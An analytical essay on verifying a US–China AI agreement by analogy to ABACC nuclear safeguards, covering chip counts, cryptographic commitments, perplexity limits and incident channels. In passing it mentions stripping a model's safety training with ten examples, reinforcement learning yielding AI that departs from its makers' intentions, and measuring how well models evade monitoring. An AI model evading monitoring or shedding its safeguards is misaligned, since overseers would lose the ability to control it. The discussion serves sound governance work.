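Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and computing power, and only computing power comes from physical objects that an inspector can find and count. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore bases most of its proposals on the specialised chips that do the calculations. Most of these chips are in the two main rival countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15 per cent.

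Inspectors could account for chips much as ABACC accounts for uranium. If a country starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, receives 400,000 and scraps 100,000, it should have 1,300,000 left. If inspectors find only 1,290,000, then 10,000 are missing, and weighing error cannot explain the gap, as it can with uranium. The opening count would be the weak point, because outsiders cannot be sure how many chips a country owned before inspections began.

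How much 10,000 missing chips matter depends on what they could do. As an illustration in round numbers, if training a leading model takes 10²⁶ calculations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, training would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw about 40 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. A rival might well notice such a site from its power supply, which is what a Brazilian diplomat used to assess Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu.

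Determined cheating could make a chip count less reliable. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice dismantled it. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips. Harack and colleagues assume that a developer could spread its training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. The most powerful gaming cards are nearly as capable as specialised chips, so an agreement would have to cover them too or leave them uncounted.

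Finished models are much harder to control than chips. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Removing uranium from a plant reduces its stock, but copying weights leaves the original intact, so an inventory would not reveal the copy. Anyone with a copy can also alter it. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Inspectors would therefore have to concentrate on training and large-scale use, which still require many chips. They could do little about a leaked model small enough to run on a home computer.

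### Checking a declared data centre

Harack and colleagues ask which agreements on AI governments could verify today, and which they could verify after five years of serious work.

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious work |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
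| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

A limit on frontier AI would be a rule about computing in data centres, so nobody could verify it yet. The Oxford report proposes a six-step method.

1. A country declares its data centres and chips. Its rival compares the list with satellite images, power lines and whatever its intelligence agencies can find out.
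2. Inspectors from both sides examine the hardware. Monitoring equipment stays behind to show whether anyone tampers with it.
3. As the data centre works, it produces "cryptographic commitments". Each is a short string of characters computed from a piece of data, such as a program or a set of weights. The string does not reveal the data, but the owner cannot later pass off different data as the original, because the string would not match.
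4. The two countries build and guard a neutral data centre together, designed so that neither can read what the other sends there.
5. The owner sends the real data to the neutral centre in encrypted form. Computers there work out the string again and compare it with the earlier one.
6. If the strings match, programs at the neutral centre test whether the data comply with the agreement. The rival can supply secret tests of its own, but it receives only the results.

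The commitments serve the same purpose as the seals on a uranium container. They also make spot checks possible, because the owner has to commit to everything before learning what the inspectors will pick. If 1 per cent of a data centre's work broke the rules, a random sample of 300 pieces would include at least one violation about 95 per cent of the time.

One way to produce the commitments is "confidential computing", a feature of some leading chips that lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the answer. The other is to add new devices to the data centre's network that make a commitment for everything that passes through. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months. Adding new features to the chips would take several years, and a rival could not check a finished chip's whole structure without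 destroying it. They estimate that a complete system would take a few years of intense work.

They deliberately based that estimate on pessimistic assumptions. Besides scattered training, they assumed that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. Still, the estimate seems optimistic. The report lists confidential computing's resistance to very sophisticated cyberattacks as a subject for research, and leaves open how difficult and expensive the network devices would be at scale. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would have strong reasons to attack both.

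Like ABACC's accounts, the method covers only what a country declares. A hidden data centre would submit no commitments, so finding it would depend on satellites, spies and the chip count.

### Methods that a rival must not see

Brazil covered its centrifuges at Resende but let inspectors measure the uranium going in and coming out. The inspectors could still work out a good deal, because any uranium-235 that entered the plant had to leave it or stay inside. An AI company has much the same motive for secrecy, since an inspector who knows the field could take good ideas home. But the electricity entering a data centre shows only roughly how much computing it does, and the same chips and power could be training a more capable model or answering customers' questions.

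AI inspectors would have one advantage over nuclear inspectors. A program can examine another program and report only whether it follows the rules, whereas no inspector could test a hidden centrifuge without looking at it. If the Oxford method works, the owner of a data centre could prove more about its compliance than Brazil did while revealing less.

For now, companies protect their secrets by cruder means. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. The assessors had seen that evidence, and they could still publish their main conclusions and mention which ones relied on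 redacted material.

METR does not compete with Anthropic, whereas ABACC's inspectors come from the neighbouring country's nuclear industry. The agency's defenders consider this its great strength. If the United States and China copied the practice, engineers from Chinese AI companies would read material that Anthropic keeps from everyone else. Neither government is likely to allow that, so the practice probably cannot be transferred. Harack and colleagues also think that human inspections could be set up quickly but would be too insecure and unreliable to support an agreement without other methods.

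Argentina and Brazil each had a national authority that kept its own nuclear accounts, and something similar is beginning to appear inside AI companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with about as much access as its own risk assessors have. The evaluators would report incidents and monitor how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A government would need figures like these about its own companies before it could report them to a rival.

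### How much is too much

The IAEA sets the amount of missing material that should worry inspectors at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. That figure is the same every year, and anyone with the right instruments can check material against it. AI rivals have no agreed equivalent.

The computing used in training was an early candidate. Gomes writes that European Union law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Sam McCandlish of Anthropic as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each, and often far less. If the computing needed for a given model fell by two-thirds each year, the 29,000 chips needed in the earlier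 example would drop to about 3,200 after two years, fewer than the smugglers' 5,000. A nuclear inspector would face the same difficulty if the 25 kilograms needed for a bomb fell to less than three.

The perplexity limit that OpenAI favours would be based on measuring the model instead. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and perplexity reflects how uncertain the model still is about what comes next. A perplexity of 2 means that it does as well as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued for this measure in November, gave the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's prediction that more transformative capabilities will emerge at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a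 perplexity of almost exactly 2 if the logarithms are natural. Pachocki did not know what those capabilities would be. He wanted developers to stop at a common limit until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

Perplexity reflects better training methods as well as more chips. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to computing power as a measure.

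Comparing different companies' perplexity scores takes some care because models read text in pieces called tokens, and each company splits text differently. Two models might both give the correct next word a one in 16 chance. If the first splits the word into two tokens, it gives each a one in four chance on average, for a perplexity of 4, while a second that splits it into four has a perplexity of 2, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Measuring perplexity per letter instead of per token would fix this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test texts.

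Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, raised more serious objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own scores, but argued that perplexity is a flawed basis for a limit because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 did almost equally well in pretraining, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the less capable model first.

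Kaplan also thinks a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from its makers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

His remaining objection is that a company could worsen its score on purpose without weakening its model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the company's training data and algorithms, which are what it most wants to hide.

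Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit would also leave companies free to discover better training methods and save them for later. Larsen and colleagues warn that somebody could steal these unused methods, or that a company leaving the agreement could use them to leap ahead. Saving them would be a form of hedging, much like keeping an enrichment plant without making bomb material. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit as a first standard to improve on if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though Pachocki did not suggest such a party.

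Kaplan would keep perplexity but also track how capable the finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Pachocki's position is similar, since he proposed "perplexity and other measurements" and admitted that his measure misses later stages of training. The longer list is probably better for companies in one country, but two hostile governments would find it harder to use. Each extra measure that depends on judgement gives them more to dispute when one accuses the other of cheating.

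### Why late detection would do more harm

Argentina and Brazil signed their first nuclear agreement in 1980, founded ABACC in 1991 and began joint inspections in 1992. AI changes much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), found that the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

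Perplexity has also been falling faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Crossing the range that worries Pachocki, from 0.7 to 0.68, would take eleven months at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one. The new rate is based on less than a year of data, and the test text came from OpenAI's own code, so it may not last.

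In the earlier model, this pace lowers d, the chance of catching a cheat in time for its rival to catch up. Say that a lead becomes decisive once one side's AI can handle tasks four times as long as the other's. A cheat whose rival stood still would get there in two doublings, or 7.2 months. If the rival needed three months to restart its own programme, inspectors would have 4.2 months to discover the cheating. Assume that they would notice it on any visit, and that visits come at random, once every six months on average. The chance of a visit in time is

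1 − e^(−4.2/6) ≈ 0.50

That is barely enough to deter cheating in the nuclear example. If AI took a year to double instead, inspectors would have 21 months, and the same visits would catch the cheat 97 per cent of the time.

The calculation probably overstates how easy cheating would be, because the doubling time comes from an industry that trains its models openly on far more chips than a secret project would have. A secret project with 10,000 chips would advance more slowly, so counting chips gains time even when inspectors miss some. However, secret projects may come to need fewer human researchers, which would make them easier to staff and leave fewer people who might talk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that research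 done by AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

Continuous monitoring of a data centre would shorten the delay, since cheats could not exploit the gaps between visits. But Harack and colleagues expect governments to ask for some delay between an activity and its verification, to protect their secrets. A longer delay would make the findings less useful.

One reply is that the American and Chinese governments could prepare inspections before they agree on any limit. South America's experience supports this, because politics caused most of the eleven-year wait. Argentina and Brazil created ABACC less than eight months after their presidents approved the common rules, because specialists had already done much of the groundwork. American and Chinese engineers could likewise develop network devices and plan a neutral data centre without a treaty. Devices that monitor chips would still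 be useful after models improved. If the work took three years and began only after leaders wanted a deal, the length of task AI can handle would double ten more times at the present rate, a thousandfold increase, before anyone could check compliance.

Preparation also has to include work in real data centres to be of much use. According to the Oxford report, AI computing will remain largely unverifiable without the political will to install verification equipment. A government might pay for research on such equipment, but it is less likely to let a rival help install it before a deal seems close.

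### Steps that cost little

Argentina and Brazil began with modest gestures, most of which have an obvious AI version.

| South American step | AI version | In the US and Chinese announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice of uranium enrichment, 1983 and 1987 | Notice before a rival trains or releases a much more capable model | Absent |
| Agreement on help after nuclear accidents, 1986 | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026 |
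| Visits to unsafeguarded plants, 1987 and 1988 | Visits to data centres | Absent |
| Regular meetings of officials and specialists | Regular talks on how to test models | Dialogue established, exchange of testing methods expected |

The incident channel is the most concrete of these, but the two governments have explained little about how it will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that no public statement had specified who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

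The dialogue could become something like the South American working group. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would help, since two countries that test models differently could not agree on whether one had crossed a limit. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, and in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. It is also unclear whether the talks have started. A week after Bessent said they had, EconoTimes still described them as due, so he may have meant only that the two governments had set them up.

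Advance notice would be easy to add, since a government could announce that one of its companies was about to train an unusually large model without revealing how the model would be trained. American companies have already disclosed more than that to one another. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores showed competitors more clearly where it stood, and Kaplan replied within two weeks with Anthropic's scores, including those of three unreleased models, as 机器之心 reported. The exchange resembles the letters in which Argentina and Brazil told each other about enrichment, although those letters passed between rival governments.

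Visits would be harder to arrange, and touring a data centre might reveal less than touring Pilcaniyeu. Engineers could judge the data centre's size from its racks of chips, cooling and power supply, but they could not see what the chips were computing. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that later inspections expose less. They also suggest tracking chips and chipmaking machines more closely, and allowing academics from different countries to discuss verification. The United States and China could each start all of these measures without the other's agreement.
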